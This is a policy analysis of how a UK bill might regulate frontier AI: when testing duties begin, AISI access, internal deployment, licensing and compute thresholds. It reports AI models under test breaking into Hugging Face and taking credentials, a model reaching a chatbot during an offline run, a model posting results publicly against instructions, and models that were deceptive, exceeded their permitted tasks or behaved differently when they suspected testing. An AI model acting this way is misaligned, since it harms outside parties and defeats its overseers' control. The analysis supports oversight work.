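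British law would be weakest against these same models. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which are easy to adopt and difficult to control once released. If a Chinese developer ignored a British decision and published the weights on a foreign website, people in Britain could download them within minutes. A regulator could stop British companies from selling services built on the model, which would protect their customers but do little to stop a criminal who had his own copy.

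### Selling into Britain from abroad

Parliament already regulates imports by setting conditions on what people may sell in Britain. A foreign toymaker has to meet British safety standards to sell to British customers. Ritchie applies the same reasoning to a model that is too easily persuaded into sexual discussions with a child. Britain could stop such a model "at the border", and it would not matter much if the United States took a different view.

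A developer may respond by skipping the UK or launching there months after everywhere else. British companies would then lack a tool that their competitors had. The loss could also affect security, because the UK would still face attackers who used these models. In October, Narayan said that frontier AI had helped two government pilots find and address more than a thousand vulnerabilities, The Tribune reports.

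Ritchie considers an extreme version of this objection, in which a model made in America helps someone start a pandemic. The virus would reach Britain anyway, and Britain would have banned a model that might have helped to find a cure. He accepts the argument where defending is easier than attacking, but says making a killer virus is much easier than stopping one, so having the model would not help much. His answer is less convincing for software, where defenders who get a model early can repair their systems before attackers find the holes. The bill should therefore let a regulator approve early access for defenders while withholding approval for general release.

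How many developers would stay out of the UK depends on how burdensome the duty is. Most of the leading companies have already agreed, in the voluntary principles adopted at Seoul, to test models before deployment, and Ritchie wants the government to enforce that promise. A British test run alongside the company's own would add little delay, but developers would have much more reason to leave if they faced a long wait for a British decision after everyone else had finished.

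### Why the duty has to begin before release

If the duty began on launch day, customers would already have the model when the regulator examined it. The bill therefore has to require something before release, but only the developer knows when release will happen. A duty that began when a company "intended" to release a model would be hard to enforce, because companies change their plans.

Drafters can avoid this problem by making notice a condition of release. The bill could forbid a developer to release a covered model in the UK unless it had notified the regulator and given AISI access at least thirty days earlier. The regulator would only need to compare the dates of notice and access with the release date, and would not have to prove what the developer intended. A developer that abandoned the launch would not be in breach.

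The thirty days might run like this:

| Days before planned launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 | The developer notifies the regulator and gives AISI access to a near-final version |
| 30 to 10 | AISI tests the model |
| 10 | AISI sends its findings to the developer and the regulator |
| 5 | The developer replies and proposes changes |
| 2 | The regulator gives its decision |
| 0 | The developer launches the model, if it may |

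If AISI finds that a cleverly worded request will get the model to plan an attack on a hospital network, ten days may be enough for the developer to add a filter, but probably not to retrain the model.

If the regulator can only advise, the developer can launch on the planned day without fixing the fault, although ministers will at least know about it. The developer also has little reason to settle a dispute over the findings quickly, since the launch gets closer while the dispute continues. Burnham's recent proposal is advisory. According to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, he has offered AISI's expertise to help evaluate companies' models independently. If a company accepts, AISI would do much the same work as it does now.

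A power to delay the launch gives developers a reason to notify the regulator earlier than the law requires, because they would have to fix the fault before launching. If retraining takes four weeks and a second round of testing takes one, the model is ready 35 days after the findings, which is 25 days after the planned launch. Had the developer given 60 days' notice, the findings would have arrived 40 days before launch, and the repaired model would have been ready five days before launch.

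A law that allowed indefinite blocking of a model would also have to require the regulator to apply a published standard and give the developer a right of appeal. The Commons committee wants the regulator to have this power, but it also lists the lack of defined harms and risk thresholds as a gap. Until ministers define these, the regulator would have no test for whether a model was too dangerous to release, even if AISI reported exactly what the model could do.

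The bill must also settle whether a developer may launch if the thirty days run out before AISI has finished. If AISI is short of staff, allowing the launch will let models out before their checks are complete, and forbidding it will keep harmless models off the market. The rule could depend on the kind of release. A developer that keeps the weights could go ahead, because the regulator can still suspend the service later, but one that plans to publish them should have to wait for an answer.

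### The comparison with medicines

Baroness Chakrabarti put the case for prior approval to Narayan when he gave evidence to Parliament's human rights committee on 25 February 2026. She asked him which regulators could block an AI system from deployment. He mentioned the conditions on automated decision-making in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and said many other areas of regulation relied on checking compliance afterwards. She then said that AI, unlike medicines, had no real prior approval regime in Britain.

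Narayan did not claim that it had one, and replied that AI was not medicine and was "much more similar to, say, the internet". He said the government had still built up AISI so that it could assess models before release, and called this mix of early assessment and later enforcement "an appropriate starting position". The exchange appears in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), an uncorrected transcript that neither speaker had had the chance to amend.

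Medicines law applies mainly when a medicine enters the market. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a company generally needs a marketing authorisation to sell or supply a medicine in the UK. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) grants one after examining the company's evidence on quality, safety and effectiveness. A chemist can make a new compound in a laboratory without this authorisation.

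Medicines are a weaker comparison for testing. The MHRA authorises a medicine for named conditions, so a trial can measure whether it works for them and what side effects it has. A general-purpose model has no such list of uses, and no trial could cover everything people will ask of it. A medicine also keeps the same formula unless the company applies to change it. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, report a worry in the technology sector that excessive regulation could stifle innovation, because developers never release AI in a final version. Continuing changes to a model are a reason not to approve it permanently, but they don't justify skipping the first test. The regulator can require another test when a model changes materially.

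The comparison with medicines only partly supports a release trigger, because a company needs the MHRA's approval before it tests an experimental drug on volunteers, and separate approval before it sells the drug. The AI equivalent of the first approval would be a rule on risky training and testing inside the company, which a release trigger leaves out.

The developer of a frontier model can withhold it until it passes a test. Nobody could have done this with the internet, which had no single developer or launch date, so Narayan's comparison of the two is a poor guide to where a duty should begin. It is reasonable as a point about range of uses, because people use both the internet and AI for almost everything. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was not persuaded by the comparison either. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) proposes a regulator with authority to test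 systems before they reach the market and to withdraw risky ones, according to Ludlam and colleagues.

### The American thirty days

The United States has adopted a similar but voluntary timetable. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gives federal agencies sixty days to design "a voluntary framework with AI developers". Developers can ask the government whether a model they are building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. Developers can then give the government access to the model for up to thirty days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". The section states that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing,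 preclearance, or permitting requirement".

The American executive order doesn't guarantee the government thirty days with a model, because "up to" sets a maximum. A developer that gave access on the afternoon before release would still comply with the wording. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, reports that a draft in May allowed up to ninety days and that some industry officials wanted fourteen. A UK bill would have to say "at least" to secure time for testing. It could usefully copy the order's timing, though, which places the period before the first trusted partners get the model, so that a developer cannot avoid the check by starting with a small group.

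The scheme may be less voluntary than it looks. TechTarget's *What Trump's AI executive order means for CIOs* (2026) suggests that taking part may be an unofficial requirement for companies with government contracts. The US government also has compulsory powers under other laws, and ten days after the order it used export controls to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Fable model.

### When another government withholds the model

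According to press reports, AISI's trouble with access in September 2026 came from Washington. The Tribune attributes the report of the White House's request to Politico, which cited two unnamed people, one of them a senior administration official. Infosecurity Magazine states as fact that the administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United States. But The Indian Express notes that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely. The institute's own letter dealt only with Mythos 5.1.

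In February, Narayan told the human rights committee that AISI's access before deployment was "unparalleled globally" and that he saw no reason to reform the institute to improve it, though he would keep the question under review. Testing later stopped, which gave him a reason for reform. When it resumed in October, he said that the government had spent weeks working with Washington and the developers to "retain access", with talks at Dumfries House in Scotland and at the United Nations in New York.

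A release trigger would not have helped with Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was not supplying the model to Britain and so would have had no duties to AISI. The trigger would matter if a developer wanted to sell a model in Britain while the White House forbade British testing. The developer could obey both governments by keeping the model off the British market, so the law would protect the public from an untested model without forcing the company to defy its own government. British customers would have to wait until the White House lifted its ban. Ministers could shorten the wait by accepting American test results, if they were allowed to see them.

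The law would be more useful against a developer that preferred not to cooperate. AISI met this problem in its first year. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, describes a 2024 report in which the Commons science committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before deployment, despite the agreement at the AI safety summit the previous November. If access had been a legal condition of release, those companies would have had to provide it or give up their British customers.

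### A tester that companies trust

Compulsion could damage AISI's existing cooperation with companies. A company that now shows AISI's testers an embarrassing result may withhold it if a regulator can use it to stop a launch. Ritchie takes this risk seriously and proposes separate bodies with strict limits on what they share with each other. He says financial regulation dealt with a similar problem decades ago, and that companies already trust AISI not to pass confidential information to Ofcom or the Competition and Markets Authority.

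He is at least as worried about keeping access voluntary. AISI currently gives companies a useful service for free. As models become more dangerous, a warning from AISI could become evidence in a negligence claim, because it would show that the company knew about the risk. A cautious lawyer might then advise the company not to ask for AISI's help, and the government would lose voluntary access when it most needed it.

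Strict separation does not fit easily with the thirty-day timetable, in which the regulator has to decide based on AISI's findings. A bill could deal with this by having AISI send the regulator its report on the compulsory test, and the developer would know this from the start. AISI would keep its findings from voluntary research earlier in development confidential unless they revealed an immediate danger to the public. Companies could then still bring AISI an unfinished model and ask about possible problems without putting the launch at risk.

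## Models that are used before release or never released

A developer can use a model for weeks or months before giving outsiders access. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview available internally from 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model on 7 April. If a UK law had required thirty days' notice of that release, Anthropic would have had to notify the regulator by 8 March, twelve days after internal use became possible. OpenAI kept GPT-4 in-house for about six months before launch, so under the same rule notice would not have been due for about the first five months.

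A rule that applies only at release does not cover what a model does before then, and it never applies to a model that the developer does not release.

### Four situations before release

Developers do very different things with unreleased models:

- A model under test is still in training, or its developer is still measuring what it can do. Nobody relies on it for work yet, but it may have tools that let it act on other computers.
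- A model in internal deployment does real work for the developer's own staff, such as writing code or reviewing security.
- A model held back for good has no launch ahead of it, because the developer never planned one or has cancelled it.
- A model whose main use is to build its successor pays for itself through the next model, so it may never need customers.

A released model can also have an unreleased version. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Staff may also let a model read private code or start training runs, which no customer could do. A duty to test the version on sale would not cover these internal versions or uses.

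Theft is a danger in all four situations. An employee, or a model acting on its own, could copy the weights and pass them to people who would strip out the safeguards. Delaney and colleagues think an outside hacker would find an internal model no easier to steal than a released one, and possibly harder, so they concentrate on insiders. A theft does not count as a release, because the developer has not made the model available to anyone, so criminals could be running a stolen model before its developer had any duties under the bill. Any duty to protect the weights therefore has to begin during training.

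### The breaches of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) attributed the breach to GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", which implies that Sol had already been released. A week later, OpenAI said that the second model was a research prototype "never intended for public release". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the breach mainly to the prototype.

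The models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, along with credentials for the company's messaging platform. They used accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected. OpenAI had begun training several research models, including the prototype, in May and June, and one of its teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May. The intrusion into Hugging Face began around 10 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm three days later.

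A release trigger would never have applied to the prototype. OpenAI would have owed duties on GPT-5.6 Sol before its launch, but checking the customer version would not have governed how OpenAI later tested the model with reduced safeguards. Even a rule that began at internal deployment would probably have missed the prototype, because it was being tested when it caused the harm. Parliament would have needed a rule that applied during training or testing.

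Most of what the public knows about this comes from OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, also published a 91-page analysis. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several warning signs weeks before the breach. Those weeks fall outside the period that METR and Redwood Research examined, and they matter most for deciding when a duty should begin.

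OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cyber tests. Mondaq reports that Anthropic found its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's account suggests that the models had internet access because of a misunderstanding between the company and its evaluation partner, and that they had not deliberately escaped. The Mondaq commentary does not identify the models. Duties that apply at release would have covered them before launch if customers already had them, but otherwise would not yet have applied. A check on the model itself would not have found the fault, which lay in how the two companies had set up the test.

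Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports another incident on 20 September, in which an OpenAI research model reached a public chatbot during a training run that was supposed to be offline. Monitoring detected this after 15 minutes, far sooner than in July, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the run. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Duties that applied at release would not have covered this model either, because it was still in training.

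### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

OpenAI had already had problems with a model in internal deployment. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026), the company built a model to work by itself for very long periods and let some staff use it under supervision. The model took unwanted actions that OpenAI's earlier tests had not predicted. In one case, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it also published them on a public website.

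The results concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the entry, but other contestants had already seen it. Six later record-breaking entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which an outside company was testing. The work of OpenAI's model had therefore spread to a competitor's model before anyone outside OpenAI could use the model that produced it.

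OpenAI paused access, trained the model further, added monitoring and then restored limited access. Duties triggered by release would not have covered any of these steps unless OpenAI had also been preparing a launch. The company itself decided when the model was safe enough to return, and it reports no serious circumvention of its safeguards since then. When it replayed earlier failures, the new safeguards still missed some, all of which it judged to be low in severity. An outside evaluator might have agreed, but nobody outside the company had a legal right to check.

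### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it on 28 September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The decision counts in favour of voluntary restraint, since no law prevented the launch.

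Whether British officials would have seen the model under a thirty-day rule depends on the launch date. If the launch had been set for 1 October, OpenAI would have had to give AISI access by 1 September, leaving almost four weeks for testing before the cancellation. If it had been set for 31 October, the deadline would have been 1 October, after the cancellation, and AISI might never have seen the model.

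If the bill's duties applied at release, they would no longer have covered GPT-6.1 Astra once OpenAI cancelled its launch. OpenAI still plans to keep refining the model, and the work could help shape later versions of GPT-6, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

AISI tested the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks (which reach victims through software they rely on) in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* adds that AISI ran the tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation.

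Under a release trigger, officials could therefore examine GPT-6 Astra but would lose the right to examine a successor that OpenAI itself trusted less. A bill could avoid this by keeping the duty in force once a developer has given notice. A developer that cancelled a launch for safety reasons would then have to explain those reasons to the regulator and say whether its staff would keep using the model.

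### Models that build their successors

Developers already use their models heavily to make new ones. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code (Kwon and Casper). *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites a later claim by Anthropic that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive on average. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

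All these figures come from the companies, which gain from appearing to be ahead. A share of code is also weak evidence of who decided what to build, and Delaney and colleagues warn that staff survey results depend on how the questions are worded and who answers them. Still, the figures show that research is already one of the main uses of these models.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains why this use might become hidden from regulators. AI researchers are an AI company's scarcest and most valuable workers, so a company gains most from a model that can do their job. The company with the best model then improves its next one fastest and pulls further ahead. At some point it may prefer to keep its best model to itself, because selling it would also help competitors.

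The authors fear that a model that hides its real aims could use its research work to gain access and resources unnoticed, or that a company could accumulate great economic and political power before governments knew what it had built. They recommend that companies test for such deception before using a model internally, restrict who can use it, and share information about its abilities with government agencies.

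Duties that applied at release would cover a successor model only from its launch. By then, an earlier model might have inserted weaknesses into the successor's code or corrupted its training data. Charnock and colleagues list both among the dangers. AISI would have thirty days to find such a fault and no right to know how the developer had built the successor.

The prediction that companies will withhold their best models has only partly come true. Delaney and colleagues believe that the period of purely internal use has shortened since GPT-4, though companies rarely publish the dates. Anthropic, however, released Mythos Preview only to selected partners and said it did not plan a general release. Companies do have a reason to release models, because they need revenue from customers to pay for training. But even if every model eventually reaches the market, a few weeks of internal use could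 have large effects if the model is doing the company's research.

### Notice when training starts

The mildest remedy would require a developer to notify the regulator when it starts a training run above a stated size. The notice could be a single page giving the planned amount of computing, the location and the expected finishing date, and would cost a large company almost nothing. For OpenAI's prototype, the regulator would have received the notice in May or June, some weeks before the breach. The notice would not have prevented the breach, but a regulator who knew that the model existed could have asked how OpenAI was containing it.

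Kwon and Casper point out that a regulator usually establishes that a company is covered before demanding information from it, but with an internal model the regulator needs the information first to know that there is anything to cover. It also can't learn of problems from users, journalists and outside researchers, as it can with a released model.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, signed in December 2025, partly covers unreleased models. Large developers must register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and renew the registration every two years. The register identifies the companies but does not list their internal models.

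A British regulator would struggle to enforce a notice rule against a developer abroad. It cannot inspect a data centre in Texas, and while training continued it would be unlikely to catch a company that had understated the size of the run. Parliament could make the notice a condition of sale, so that a developer had to show at launch that it had reported the run at its start. This would work for most models that reach British customers, but not for models that developers never release.

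For models that never go on sale, the duty would have to apply to the company. Any company that supplies a frontier model in the UK could be required to report all its large training runs, including those for models it does not intend to release. Kwon and Casper consider, among other penalties, restricting a company's outside sales until it shows that it has complied internally. OpenAI would have a strong reason to report its research models if its British sales of ChatGPT depended on it. Ministers would probably hesitate to suspend a service used by millions of people because the company had failed to report a different model, so the bill would also need fines. A company with no British customers could ignore both the sales restriction and the fines.

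### Regular reports on internal use

California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise the risks from internal use every quarter and to explain in their published safety frameworks how they manage those risks, including the risk that a model gets round its developer's oversight. They must also review their safeguards before they deploy a model or use it "extensively internally". New York's law is almost identical. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company can give a model to a few hundred engineers and argue that the use is still experimental.

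The timetable is slow for models that change every day. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, but if the company treats each change as minor, no new disclosure is due until the next quarterly summary. Delaney and colleagues would add a new report whenever a substantially more capable or riskier model enters internal use. The company would also have 14 days to write a new safety argument if events seriously undermined its earlier one.

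Incident reports are due sooner. California allows 15 days to report a critical safety incident, New York allows 72 hours, and both require a report within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If the Hugging Face breach had qualified and the 15 days had started on 20 July, when OpenAI linked the attack to its models, California's deadline would have been 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

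Narayan's promised duty to report near misses could do more, because it could cover the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team noticed in late May. But the team would have to recognise the event as a near miss. OpenAI has since admitted that the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know its full significance.

Developers would need staff time and some computing to write the reports. Charnock and colleagues want the reports to cover what tasks the models do, how long they work without human direction, and how many of their changes to training systems a human expert reviews. Repeated testing takes the most resources, and they suggest limiting it to major updates or once every 90 days. They note that companies already run many of the same tests before a public release.

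The greater weakness is that California cannot independently check the summaries it receives, which do not include the underlying test results. It protects some employees who report concerns, and their reports may be the only way officials learn that a summary is false. A UK regulator would have the same problem, made worse because British law would do little to protect an engineer in San Francisco.

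Britain could at least save developers work by accepting the documents they prepare for California. It would have to get them directly from the developers because, according to Kwon and Casper, foreign regulators are not among the bodies to which California officials may pass reports.

### The EU's duties before market entry

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to manage serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle". They must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a source of risk and guard against theft by insiders or by the model itself. They must also report serious incidents, even if they never release the model.

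The European AI Office still receives the most useful evidence at release. When a signatory places a model on the market, it sends the Office a detailed report with test results. For a model that stays inside the company, the Office mainly receives a general description of the company's safety procedures, according to Kwon and Casper.

It is also unsettled whether the AI Act covers internal deployment at all (Pistillo, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, 2025). Kwon and Casper think the Act would cover most internal models in regular use, through the recital on developers' own systems. The main exception, in Article 2(6), is for AI that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, and they argue that speeding up the development of commercial models should not count as such research. Article 2(8) separately excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the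 market or enters service. They suggest this exclusion covers only work done before any deployment, including internal deployment. Even on their reading, OpenAI's July prototype would probably have been exempt, because the company was still testing it.

The Code's main burden on developers is having to reassess a model as it gains abilities or tools. Developers decide which changes are material, so a regulator may find it hard to prove that an assessment was due. A UK bill could require companies to provide copies of what they send to the EU. This would take them little extra work, but would give Britain the same limited information about unreleased models. To learn more, Parliament would have to require the detailed report when internal deployment begins, and define that moment better than California has.

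### A licence to train

Licensing would require developers to get official approval before training a model. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief that predates the superintelligence bill the group drafted for Alex Sobel, proposes such a system. Developers would need a licence to train any model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and would have to submit plans for reducing risks and for shutting the model down. Operators of data centres able to perform more than 10^17 operations per second would need a separate licence and would have to check who their customers were. Firms that built applications on a licensed model would need a third type of licence, which they would get automatically if they added no significant capability.

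The data centre licence would apply to sites much too small to train such a model alone. At 10^17 operations per second, a site would have to run continuously for 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to reach 10^25 operations. This low threshold makes it harder for a developer to avoid the rules by spreading its training over many sites, but it also covers operators who will never train a frontier model. The application licence would apply to thousands of ordinary firms, far more than the "handful" in Labour's manifesto.

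Of the four remedies, only licensing could have stopped OpenAI's prototype before training began. But the regulator would have had to decide from a plan, before anyone could measure the model's capabilities. A regulator deciding this way would sometimes block harmless models and could still approve unsafe ones. Every delay would also leave expensive computers idle. ControlAI would go further and prohibit AI systems from improving other AI systems, which would ban work that leading developers now do every day.

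Enforcement would be strongest at data centres in Britain, which inspectors can visit, and weak elsewhere. A developer that was refused a British licence could train its model in another country. The regulator could then stop it from selling the model to British customers, but that would not affect a developer that wanted the model only for its own research. Unless other countries adopted similar licences, much of the effect might be to move training out of Britain.

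### Research and trade secrets

Developers have reasonable objections to duties that apply before release. A model that helps to design its successor is both in use and part of an experiment, so the law cannot easily separate use from research. Kwon and Casper accept that a badly drawn line between the two could burden legitimate research and discourage useful experiments. Developers also create many short-lived versions of a model, most of which never matter. Delaney and colleagues would limit the burden by letting companies report only on the riskiest model in a group of similar ones and ignore minor changes.

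OpenAI's withdrawn model partly supports the objection. Limited internal use revealed faults that the company's earlier tests had missed, and a law requiring official approval before any employee could try a model would have delayed that discovery. This is a good argument against requiring approval at that stage, but a much weaker one against requiring notices and incident reports, which would let the work continue.

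Developers' own statements also make it hard to treat all work before release as ordinary research. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* acknowledged that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

Trade secrets are a harder problem. Early notice could reveal a major training run long before the product appears, and a detailed report could show competitors how a company uses AI in its research. Charnock and colleagues add that news of one company moving more computing power to internal research could push others to do the same. Details of safeguards might also help a dishonest employee, or even a model, get round them. Charnock and colleagues propose publishing only summaries and giving the sensitive parts in confidence to regulators or trusted outside experts. Regulators in banking, nuclear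 power and medicines already handle such secrets, but a UK bill would have to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests and fund secure storage.

Confidentiality would not satisfy a foreign government that did not want the information to leave its country. After the reported White House instructions of September 2026, an American developer might need the US government's permission before telling British officials about an unreleased model. It would be more likely to get permission to report an incident or the start of a training run than to share test results or the model itself.

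## Defining the models by training compute

A bill whose duties applied at release would still need a threshold to exclude the thousands of weaker models that people publish, such as speech recognisers and translation tools. Most laws on frontier models base this threshold on training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) gives several reasons for defining the models by training compute. Training any model requires compute, and more compute generally produces a more capable model. The developer can estimate the total before training starts, and an outsider can verify it afterwards. Training at the frontier also costs millions of dollars, so a high threshold leaves out universities, individual researchers and small companies without exempting them by name.

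### How to calculate training compute

The usual estimate for a language model is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of a word. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to make a prediction. The training software then performs about four more operations per parameter to calculate how to adjust the model.

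Many large models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so the formula counts only these active parameters. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, has 49 billion active parameters, so each training token takes about 294 billion operations (6 × 49 billion). The model would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP after about 34 trillion tokens, and the California and New York threshold of 10^26 after about 340 trillion. The number of tokens it was trained on is unknown, so the formula can't show whether it passes either threshold.

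Developers also train models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software rewards successful attempts. This takes about eight operations per parameter per token if the developer trains on every attempt, because the model has to write each attempt before learning from it. Suppose Mistral had first trained the model on 30 trillion tokens of existing text, which takes 8.8 × 10^24 operations, and then on 5 trillion tokens of the model's own attempts, which takes another 2 × 10^24. The total would be about 1.08 × 10^25, just over the European threshold, so the model would cross it only if the law counted both stages.

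A regulator can check a developer's reported training compute against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run. For example, 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of top speed for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. If the developer reported 8 × 10^24 operations for a model trained on that cluster, the regulator could ask how the remaining compute was used. There may be an innocent explanation, such as failed experiments or other models, but the developer would have to produce records to support it.

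### The thresholds in existing laws and bills

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model is in its most advanced class, models with "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model, exceptionally, does not present such risks. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the European Commission can also put a model below 10^25 FLOP in this class, based on factors such as its parameters, training data, test results and number of users. Under Recital 111 of the Act, training compute includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment, such as generating synthetic data (training material written by another model).

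California's threshold is ten times higher, and developers can't rebut it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a training run intended to exceed the threshold, so it needs to know at the start of training whether the law applies.

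SB 53 counts the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", an approach that would also suit a British bill aimed at a few developers. A small firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and briefly fine-tunes it has used very little computing power itself. The resulting model may still be a frontier model, but the firm has probably not become a frontier developer.

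New York has adopted the same definition in place of a more elaborate one. According to the National Law Review, the earlier version of the RAISE Act required the compute to have cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by "knowledge distillation", which means using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. The amending bill that the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January contains neither provision and repeats California's rule on what counts. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* confirms that the final version follows California. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed the amendments on 27 March, and they take effect on 1 January 2027.

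South Korea uses 10^26 operations as one test among several. Its AI Basic Act and implementing decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act* says that the safety duties apply only if a system's training took at least 10^26 operations, the system is state of the art, and it could have widespread and significant effects on life, safety or fundamental rights. A model above the compute threshold can therefore fall outside these duties once it is no longer state of the art. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* shows that the draft decree left the additional criteria to the science minister, who would consider technological progress and the degree of risk.

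Eichen gives the Korean threshold in operations *per second*, which must be a mistake, because the draft decree refers to cumulative computation. The same mistake appears in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Pistillo and colleagues compare training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be the car's speed. If the mistake got into a statute, a developer could avoid the law by training the same model on fewer chips for longer.

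Among American bills, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September, comes closest to applying its duties at release. It would require anyone who develops a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to join a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material on request, including the model's code and weights. Developers could not deploy the system until they complied, and the bill defines deployment as releasing the system, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day.

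Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, a developer could release a model that did badly in the tests, provided that the developer had taken part and supplied what the department asked for. The bill also leaves unclear whether fine-tuning or reinforcement learning counts towards the 10^26 threshold. Its definition of "computing power" adds to the uncertainty by including the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" models, which could be read to include serving customers. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning, its lawyers would have an incentive to argue that only the first run was training, since the two together exceed 10^26.

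| Law or bill | Threshold (operations) | Other tests for the model | What counts | Who can change the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 | Developer can rebut; Commission can add models below the threshold | Computation meant to improve the model before deployment | European Commission |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Must be general-purpose | Original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | State legislature |
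| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 | Must be general-purpose | Same as California | State legislature |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | At least 10^26 | State of the art; potential for widespread and significant effects | Cumulative training computation | Government, by decree |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | More than 10^26 | None | Not stated | Energy secretary, with approval by Congress |

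### How many models pass each threshold

The number of models above a fixed threshold rises quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, cite estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI that, in April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 FLOP and two had passed 10^26. The largest model released in 2024 that appears in Epoch's data is GPT-4o, at 3.8 × 10^25, so California's threshold would have covered none of the models in that data at the end of 2024. Kumar and Manning forecast the following totals, with 90% intervals in brackets:

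| By the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

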